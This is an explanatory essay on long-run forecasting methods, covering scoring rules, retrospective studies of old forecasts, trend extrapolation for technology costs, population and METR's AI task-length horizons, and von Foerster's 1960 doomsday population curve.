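# Forecasting humanity's long-run future: trend extrapolation, theories of social change, and the requirements for a better method

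## What long-run forecasts claim and how they can be judged

Long-run forecasting means predicting what will happen to a society, an economy or humanity as a whole ten or more years ahead. Some long-run forecasts include a probability, though most old ones do not. The US government first used formal forecasting in 1929, when President Hoover set up a research committee on social trends, according to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a 1982 chapter from the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of Congress. After the Second World War, much of the work moved into think tanks. The best known were RAND, which the US Air Force created, and the Hudson Institute, which the RAND strategist Herman Kahn co-founded in 1961.

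In an essay from the Hudson Institute, Kahn identified simple extrapolation from current trends and the use of historical examples as the field's two basic methods. Extrapolation means fitting a curve or a statistical model to the past values of some quantity and extending it forward. Much of its appeal is that the forecaster need not know why the quantity changes, but the method still involves judgement. Kahn's example is a country whose economy grew by 2 percent a year for a long time and by 6 percent a year for the last ten. Over the next thirty years, the economy would grow to 1.8 times its present size at the slower rate and 5.7 times at the faster one. The data do not determine which rate to use. Kahn said the analyst has to ask what caused the faster growth, but he admitted that an analyst can usually rationalize either choice.

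Historical examples, used systematically, become a theory of social change, an account of what causes societies to move from one condition to another. The forecaster finds earlier cases that resemble the present and expects a similar outcome. Early European sociologists went furthest. According to the encyclopedia article *Social Forecasting*, they believed that societies pass through inevitable stages, so that anyone who knew a society's stage could predict what came next. In Understanding Society's *Large predictions in history*, the philosopher Daniel Little makes much the same distinction as Kahn. Some predictions rest on a theory of underlying processes, as when a biologist projects the spread of a disease through an isolated population of birds. Others rest on a robust trend, as when someone predicts water shortages in dry southern Utah in a few decades because more and more people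 are settling there. Little thinks neither basis is promising for predicting large-scale history.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Much writing about the future does not make forecasts, or its authors say it does not. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A projection is a claim about what follows if certain assumptions hold, and JRC's *Climate projection*, a glossary entry from the European Commission's research centre, says those assumptions "may or may not be realized". A scenario commits its author to even less. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines it as a plausible and internally consistent description of how the future may develop, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

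These distinctions tend to get lost in practice. The *Global 2000 Report*, which a US government team delivered to President Carter in 1980, warned that its results were "projections, not forecasts", and that they assumed no major change in present policies. Marion Clawson, reviewing it in Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century*, argued that if analysts pick their assumptions because they seem reasonable, the projection will differ little from a forecast of what they think most probable. He also noted that a number of the projections used the word "forecast". Readers also took the projections as forecasts. Time's *A presidential panel finds the global outlook extremely bleak* quoted the report's opening condition, "If present trends continue", and two sentences later referred to "this particular forecast".

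The assumption of unchanged policy caused the most trouble. Clawson called it always unrealistic, since people change policies that produce results they dislike. The Heritage Foundation's *Half-Truths and Consequences*, a hostile and openly partisan critique, compared it to projecting that a train will hit a man on the tracks "if present trends continue", as though he would not jump. The assumption also makes projections harder to judge, because once policy changes, their authors can correctly say that events have not refuted them. So it seems fair to treat a projection as a forecast whenever its authors chose the assumptions they thought most likely and offered the result as a guide to action.

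A forecast's result can also depend mostly on its assumptions. In its middle series for *Global 2000*, the Census Bureau projected a world population of 6.4 billion in 2000. A University of Chicago centre, using the same data and essentially the same technique, projected 5.88 billion. The two teams differed over how quickly birth rates would fall. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, roughly halfway between the two projections.

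Scenarios are harder to judge by whether they come true, and often they shouldn't be judged that way. Rejeski and Olson's *Has Futurism Failed?* describes how planners at Royal Dutch Shell took up Kahn's scenario technique in the late 1960s. Their exercises led the company to face the possibility of disrupted Middle Eastern oil supplies, and it diversified its sources before the embargo of 1973–74. The scenarios were useful even though nobody had assigned a probability to an embargo. But a planner who says that a scenario is likely is making a forecast, even if the document doesn't call it one.

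### When the past stops being a guide

Both approaches work only if something about the past still holds in the future. A statistical regime change is a change in the relationships that generated the past data, so that a model fitted to that data no longer holds. The term does not refer to the fall of a government, although that can cause a regime change in this sense.

The postwar baby boom is a clear example. American birth rates had been falling for generations before the Second World War, so a demographer in the 1930s had good reason to project further decline. After the war, couples married younger and had more children, and the old trend no longer held. In the 1960s, births began to fall again. *Social Forecasting* notes that demographers missed both the boom and the start of its decline. It uses the political scientist William Ascher's term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping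 an assumption long after the data have contradicted it. A turbulent period is one in which one or more regime changes occur. The two decades after 1945 were turbulent for birth rates but may have been quiet for some other quantity, so it makes little sense to call a period turbulent without saying for what.

### Scoring a forecast

The standard tool for scoring probabilities comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was bothered by forecasters who hedged to suit the scoring scheme instead of saying what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score that removes the incentive to hedge. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

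A forecast of 0.8 for an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Suppose that events of this kind have happened 30 percent of the time in the past. A forecaster who knows nothing else, and so writes down 0.3, scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the event had not happened, the forecast of 0.8 would have scored 0.64 and the forecast of 0.3 only 0.09. One event therefore settles very little, and scorers average over many. (Brier's own version adds the squared error for the event to the squared error for its not happening. That doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question, so his scale runs from 0 to 2.)

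Squaring the error removes forecasters' incentive to report a probability they don't believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. With a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

The forecaster who wrote 0.3 was supplying a baseline, a simple forecast used for comparison. The usual choices are "no change" and "the past average". A method has skill if it is more accurate than the baseline. Brier worked through ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Stating a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasters' error was about 55 percent lower. That baseline was harder to beat than one available in advance, because 0.3 was the share of occasions on which it did rain. A constant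 forecast of 0.2, which somebody might have taken from climate records, would have scored 0.44.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. In a series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more. They were overconfident, and could have improved by lowering their high probabilities. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. In a stable climate, someone who forecasts the long-run average frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

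### Why the old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to assess how well people have forecast the long run. His main finding was that the record is very hard to learn from, even with tools like these and half a century of forecasts for the year 2000 that are now due for checking. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more.

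Much long-run forecasting is too vague to judge. One forecast from 1983 was that large corporate farms managed by absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000. Checking it would require knowing how large a farm had to be and how many farms would be significant. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to check. The measured value was about 370, and readers can decide whether that is close enough.

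Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the sources that the checkers found gave figures for other years, so they had to guess. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study that Muehlhauser commissioned, Mullins (2018) encountered forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, and about gross national product, a term that had gone out of use. A regime change can end a trend and also remove the means of measuring it, so the forecasts that would reveal most about turbulent periods may be the most likely to drop out of the sample.

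Forecasters also mostly gave no probabilities, or wrote only "likely." Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener came closer than most in *The Year 2000* (1967), which listed a hundred technical innovations they called "very likely" before the century's end. They added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2017) reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of the list accurate. If Kahn and Wiener had given every item a probability of 0.9, their average Brier score (on the scale from 0 to 1) would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from giving every item 0.5. But they may have meant only that most items had a good chance. Muehlhauser leans towards the harsher reading, partly because they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five.

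Even a clear hit rate means little without a baseline. A forecaster can always be right by predicting that world population will exceed five billion in ten years, and can look perfectly calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Nobody polled other informed people about Kahn and Wiener's hundred items in 1967, so we can't tell whether their 45 percent hit rate was good.

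Muehlhauser's remaining complaint is that forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate. Sponsors seldom planned to check the results, and as far as he could tell, the people who made or paid for even the most prominent studies never checked them. Forecasters also rarely competed on the same questions, unlike those in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments. Muehlhauser also cautions that without a randomized design, a difference in accuracy between two methods may have little to do with the methods, and that old questions may not resemble the ones people care about now.

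Mullins's study is the most determined attempt to get around these problems, though it has difficulties of its own. She and her colleagues at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology took 769 forecasts from sixteen documents and could verify 435. They counted a forecast as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and its stated date. About 35 percent succeeded. This rule can be oddly lenient. A forecast made in 1980 of 6.35 billion people in 2000 would pass, because the world reached that number a few years late. As a baseline, Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time, but this figure depends on the assumption that events could fall anywhere in a 59-year window.

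She concluded that every forecasting method in the sample beat a random guess, but her test does not support that for all of them. She tested whether each method did significantly worse than 21 percent, the success rate she used for a random guess, and passing that test does not show that a method did better. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17 percent of the time. Models and trend analyses, at 38 percent and above, did beat the 21 percent benchmark, but Muehlhauser does not find that benchmark convincing. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

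### Three ways for a method to fail

People who say that long-run forecasting has failed can mean that it is impossible or that the methods tried so far have a bad record. The philosopher Karl Popper made the first claim, arguing that no method can predict the course of history. A record can be bad in three ways.

A forecasting method can give wrong answers. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and marked only 3 percent of the physicist Michio Kaku's as accurate. Even allowing for strict marking, Kaku's method produced false predictions.

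A forecasting method can give answers too vague to be wrong. Luu could not calculate an accuracy percentage for Alvin Toffler or John Naisbitt, two of the best-selling futurists of the last century, because their predictions were too vague. Loose wording and loose scoring also allow the same record to receive very different scores. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy, but Luu scored the list Diamandis had cited and got 7 percent. Vagueness is the failure forecasters are least likely to notice, because no event can prove a vague forecast wrong.

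A method can also fail by doing no better than a baseline. This failure is the easiest to overlook from outside, because such a method can still be right nearly all the time. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect record and attributes it mostly to very conservative predictions, although Caplan often made them by taking the other side of someone's bet, so at least one person disagreed. Conversely, a forecaster who is often wrong can still beat a baseline. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (2022), reports that Isaac Asimov got about half of his predictions right, many of them decades ahead and far from obvious. That record could still show skill if other informed people would have got only a tenth of them right. Karnofsky concedes that he has no quantitative benchmark and is judging the difficulty by eye.

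A method's skill can also vary over time. It may be clearly more accurate than a forecast of "no change" through thirty calm years but less accurate in the five years that mattered most, and an average over the whole period will hide that failure.

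## The case for extrapolating trends, and how the errors grow

People extrapolate trends because most large quantities change slowly. A country's population ten years from now will consist mostly of people who are alive today, and its output will come mostly from workers, buildings and institutions it already has. Rates of change can persist too. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) contrasts coal with solar power. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and its price has varied by a factor of about three over 150 years. Solar modules fell from $256 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. A forecaster who knew nothing about mining or semiconductors could have predicted both prices roughly correctly for decades by assuming that each trend would continue.

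Such examples are easy to pick afterwards. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis set up a fairer test in a series of competitions that began in 1982. Forecasters received the earlier part of many real time series, mostly from business and economics, and had to forecast the part that the organizers held back. In the first competition, with 1,001 time series, elaborate statistical methods were no more accurate on average than simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight than old ones. The third, with 3,003, gave a similar result. Complex methods have since done better. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won the 2018 round, and machine learning won the 2020 round, which used Walmart's sales data. The forecasts also covered short periods, at most six years for yearly data in the early rounds, so the competitions are only indirect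 evidence about the long run, but they do suggest that a simple trend is a harder baseline to beat than it looks.

The extrapolators' other argument is that a fitted model comes with an estimate of its own error.

### The random walk with drift

The obvious way to fit a trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past values. That treats every departure from the line as temporary, so a bad year has no effect on later ones. Farmer and Lafond use a model called a random walk with drift, in which the effects of shocks last:

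*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the natural logarithm of the quantity in year *t*, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly growth rate), and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *σ*. If a recession takes 3 percent off a country's output, the forecaster starts from the lower level and does not expect the economy to catch up.

To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds *τ* times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. The forecast can then go wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and *τ* independent shocks with variance *σ*² each have a total variance of *σ*²*τ*. The estimated drift will also be slightly off. An average over *m* years has a variance of *σ*²/*m*, and because the forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by *τ*, this adds *σ*²*τ*²/*m*. Together:

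variance of the error = *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term is larger until the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, the error from misjudging the drift is larger.

For a quantity with 50 years of data and yearly shocks of about 2 percent, the variance of the forecast error 50 years ahead is 0.0004 × (50 + 50) = 0.04, so the standard deviation is 0.2 in logs. The outcome has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between 18 percent below the central forecast and 22 percent above it, and a 95 percent chance of falling within a factor of about 1.5 of it. The forecaster also has to estimate *σ*, which widens the range slightly with 50 years of data and a great deal with five. If the model is right, the forecast is remarkably precise for one that looks 50 years ahead.

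### A test on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond backtested the method, meaning that they forecast past costs using only earlier data. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Starting from each possible past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's recent volatility so that they could pool the results across technologies.

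The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the plain formula gives, apparently because shocks come in runs, with one unusually good year tending to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose its value, 0.63, to fit the errors, which it did well at nearly every horizon. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only about 0.25, a value their own test rejected. Fitting twenty horizons with one adjustable number is still a decent result, but the backtest is better evidence for how the errors grow than for how large they are.

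Forecasts also became more accurate as they used longer histories, up to 16 years, the longest that enough of the series allowed. If drifts changed often, old data would mislead, and a short recent window would do better. Some trends in the sample did break, and the model makes no special allowance for breaks, so the forecast errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to ruin this kind of forecasting.

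I̶t would be a mistake to stretch that conclusion to trends in general.

The study used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, but a forecaster in the past would not have had that record. The 13 technologies it dropped include crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. About three quarters of those it kept are chemicals and metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those series stop just before the oil crisis, which would have been the hardest test of the forecasts. At horizons beyond eleven years, where data are scarcer, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

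Trend extrapolation produces forecasts that can be checked against what happens. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast that solar modules would keep getting about 10 percent cheaper each year, and they gave a 5 percent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### When the drift itself changes

The formula accounts for random shocks and for error in estimating a fixed drift, but not for the chance that the drift will change, which is usually the larger risk to a fifty-year forecast.

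If growth in the earlier example falls by one percentage point at the start of the forecast and never recovers, the logarithm after fifty years is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 lower, so the quantity is 39 percent smaller than forecast. That is a shortfall of two and a half standard deviations, and under the formula the chance of one at least that large is about 1 in 160. Yet a one-point fall in growth is not unusual. In Kahn's example of the fast-growing country, the two plausible growth rates were four points apart.

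The forecaster would also be slow to notice the error. After ten years, the quantity is 0.1 below the forecast in logs, but the standard deviation at that horizon is 0.07, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap takes about 24 years to exceed two standard deviations, when nearly half the forecast period is over.

A modeller can let the drift change over time. If it moves at random by a tenth of a percentage point a year, that alone adds about 0.043 to the fifty-year variance, more than doubling it, and this part of the variance grows roughly with the cube of the horizon. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that errors would grow faster if drifts varied, though they found no strong sign of this within twenty years. But the modeller has to decide how much the drift can vary, and a stable record contains little information about that.

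Their paper also contains an extrapolation that has gone wrong. Extending the past growth of solar energy, they got a fifth of the world's energy consumption by 2027, though they warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. A share cannot grow exponentially for long anyway, since it has to stop at 100 percent. (Some fitted curves have the opposite defect and reach infinity at a finite date.)

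### Population projections

Demographers get better results by extrapolating the parts of a population instead of the total. They start with the number of people of each age and sex, then apply assumed rates of death, birth and migration year by year. Population is among the most predictable social quantities a few decades ahead because many of the people involved have already been born. Everyone who will be over thirty in 2054 was alive in 2024, and so were most of the women who will give birth in the next two decades. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was about 3 percent too high.

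Further out, population projections depend increasingly on people not yet born and on how many children they will have. In its latest revision, the United Nations (2024) projected that world population would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The figure for 2100 was 700 million lower than the UN had projected a decade earlier. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*, the UN's estimate of the chance that population would peak this century rose from 30 to 80 percent over the same decade. This change shows how little anyone knew about the second half of the century, though it doesn't prove that the earlier probability was wrong.

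Fertility accounts for much of the change. The UN's older central projections assumed that birth rates would settle near replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman, at which a population eventually stops growing or shrinking, but in many countries they kept falling below it. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* reports that the UN attributed the earlier peak partly to lower fertility in some of the largest countries, especially China, whose population the UN now expects to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100.

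Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, accuses the UN of consistently underestimating the decline. He cites its projections for 2100, which fell from 11.2 billion in 2015 to 10.9 billion in 2019 and then to the present figure. But the projection from a decade before the latest revision must have been about 10.9 billion, so the UN had first revised its figure upwards to reach 11.2 billion. He has a stronger complaint about births, which he puts at 146 million in 2012 and 132 million in 2025. In the UN's central projection, births rise again from 2025, mostly because of sub-Saharan Africa. This projection may be another case of assumption drag.

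Other forecasters expect an earlier peak. Dougan cites a forecast in *The Lancet* that the population will peak at 9.73 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.79 billion by 2100. In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick forecast a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056. According to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), they found that fertility was still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories and had clearly levelled off in none.

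These forecasts start from nearly the same population and differ mainly in the fertility they assume, which corresponds to drift in the formula. Ignoring changes in mortality, a fertility rate of 1.8 makes each generation about 86 percent as large as the last, and a rate of 1.5 makes it 71 percent as large. After three generations, the first population is at 63 percent of its starting size and the second at 36 percent. The recent data support the lower forecasts for the next few decades, but they do not settle the level at which fertility will stop falling.

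Dougan's own forecast extends such a rate for centuries. He fits a curve to past fertility, assumes it levels off at 1.35, and projects that the world's population will fall to ten million in 2549. If fertility levels off at 0.6 instead, the date is 2273. The American baby boom reversed a falling fertility trend for almost twenty years, yet Dougan defends his assumption of permanent decline by saying that no advanced economy has ever reversed one.

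### The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

One of the most widely quoted trends of 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. For each AI model, it then fits a curve relating the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long the AI spends working.

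In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a newer model had reached about 12 hours by early 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks were becoming too short to tell the best models apart, and in May METR began to label readings above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

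The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate chosen, as it did for Kahn's country. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes two METR estimates, a doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. The table expresses the results in working time, using the 2,000-hour work year and 167-hour work month from *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software. Each row starts from 12 hours.

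| Doubling time | Growth over three years | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 48 times | 580 hours, or about 3.5 work months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 330 times | 4,000 hours, or about 2 work years |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 1,000 times | 12,000 hours, or about 6 work years |

The 131-day estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which by itself allows 112-fold to 1,200-fold growth. Tenfold growth a year falls just inside that interval, so the last two rows may describe the same trend.

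Extending the fastest rate for ten years gives a horizon of some 60 million work years, which is hard to interpret. METR's measure includes only coherent tasks that people can't easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. Few coherent tasks take one person even six years.

Even a forecast less than a year ahead can soon look wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, used the trend to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within two months, after the 12-hour estimate came out, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

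The measurements are weaker for longer tasks. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons grow tenfold a year, that is only about four months of growth. The doubling time, which matters far more for a forecast, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

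Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty relates to length for tasks that take a work year.

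METR also stresses that the tasks are tidier than most real work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons inferred from the benchmark are 33 to 41 times longer than those on the companies' own work. He reconstructed his benchmark figures from another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a trend in one kind of task is a poor guide to the level of performance on another.

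Whether the trend will continue depends on what is driving it, which the fitted line does not show. METR's original line had an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But other curves can fit the same points, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes the exponential reading. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it sees no slowdown yet. It adds that before a slowdown begins, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling, so forecasters can infer very little about where a ceiling might be from not seeing one yet.

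People who expect a slowdown have to argue from causes. *METR Time Horizons*, the post that put growth at tenfold a year, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of computing spending and so could no longer grow so much faster than the total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes about 46 percent of past growth in the horizon (range 31 to 71 percent) to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If those shares held and computing power grew half as fast, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about 4.9 months, and the horizon after three years would be a little under 1 work year instead of 6 work years.

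## Growth curves that reach infinity, from von Foerster to Roodman

The forecasts of technology costs and population described so far assume growth rates that stay constant, vary randomly or fall. But over thousands of years, the growth rate of the world economy has risen. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the rate first passed 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred.

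A forecaster who extends that acceleration gets a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Neither the population nor the economy can become infinite, so it is unclear what to conclude from a curve that fits the past well but implies an impossible future. The best-known date from such a curve, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

### How a quantity reaches infinity

When something grows exponentially, its growth rate stays the same however large it gets. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with size. The usual equation is

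d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+*k*)

where *N* is the size of the population or economy, *a* is a constant, and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. Dividing both sides by *N* gives a growth rate of *aN*^*k*. If *k* is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *k* is 1, a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by *N*^(1+*k*) and integrate. It turns out that *N*^(−*k*) falls in a straight line:

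*N*^(−*k*) = *ak*(*t*₀ − *t*)

When *k* is 1, the left side is simply 1/*N*. A line that slopes downwards has to reach zero at some date, here *t*₀, and 1/*N* reaches zero only if *N* becomes infinite. Rearranging gives

*N* = *C*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^(1/*k*)

where *C* is another constant, (*ak*)^(−1/*k*).

With *k* near 1, the doubling time is about half the time left. A population with 100 years to go doubles in 50 years, again in the next 25 and again in the next 12 and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. For other values of *k*, the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−*k*)) times the time left.

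The growth rate is 1/*k* divided by the time left until the curve reaches infinity, so someone who accepts the equation can calculate the date from current growth. With *k* at 1, growth of 2 percent a year leaves 50 years, and growth of 1 percent leaves 100. The date is very sensitive to whether today's growth rate lies on the curve.

### More people, more ideas

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply until they compete for food, and their numbers level off along an S-shaped logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition is in effect one player in a game against nature, so extra members may make everyone safer and better fed. Their model therefore lets the growth rate rise with population. They proposed this as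 a hypothesis to test on data and did not derive it from anything more basic.

Economists later gave it a firmer basis. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, credits Michael Kremer, who in 1993 combined a theory of technological progress with population estimates going back a million years. In Kremer's argument, each person has a small chance of making a useful discovery in a given year, so twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. Everyone can use a discovery at once, which is not true of a field or a plough. If each discovery raises productivity by a fixed percentage, technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people. In a poor farming society, better technology mostly feeds more people and leaves each of them about as poor as before, so population keeps pace with technology. Population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its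 own size, which is the equation with *k* equal to 1.

Kremer also had evidence that did not come from fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. As the theory predicts, by about 1500 the larger regions had more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. But there are only five cases, and the larger regions also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

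### The doomsday paper

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. He had also trained as a magician, according to MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, a historian's account based on von Foerster's archive. With two students, he collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

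*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.990

The exponent of 0.990 corresponds to a *k* of 1.01 in the notation used here, though the paper uses *k* for the exponent itself. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, which looks like a slip, because its own formula gives 0.50, or about 33 years in 1960.

The estimate of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November 2026 was both a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact date a joke and points out that the published estimate had an error of 5.5 years either way. The fit therefore gave a range from 2021 to 2032. Even that range was too narrow, because it assumed the equation was right and reflected only how closely the 24 population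 estimates determined the date.

Von Foerster and colleagues made bold claims about the reliability of their forecast. They wrote that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that a forecaster in 1960 had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That figure compares the 69 years ahead with the 1,958 years behind, which makes an enormous extrapolation look small. On their curve, population doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1958. It would double another five times before the end of 2024, and infinitely many more times before doomsday.

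They also ran the curve backwards for fun. It gives a plausible-sounding 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The paper was partly a reply to people who worried about famine. For two thousand years, its authors said, technology had always kept up with population, and they expected it to do so for at least three more generations. Our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, they concluded: "They will be squeezed to death." (An earlier draft, MacEachern found, had them choking.)

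They thought a control mechanism could prevent this, and called it a "people-stat" by analogy with a thermostat. It would hold population at a chosen level, though they thought the level mattered less than finding a way to hold it. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, the mechanism would have to lower the birth rate. They calculated that the rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 value, or a little over two children per family. They mentioned that others had suggested legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, but did not endorse these ideas. MacEachern points out that readers could not tell whether the people-stat meant birth control or coercion.

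A woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, read about the paper in *Time* and wrote to von Foerster. She said that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

### When the curve stopped fitting

The table compares the published curve with United Nations estimates of the actual population. The last column gives the yearly growth that the curve requires at each date.

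| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

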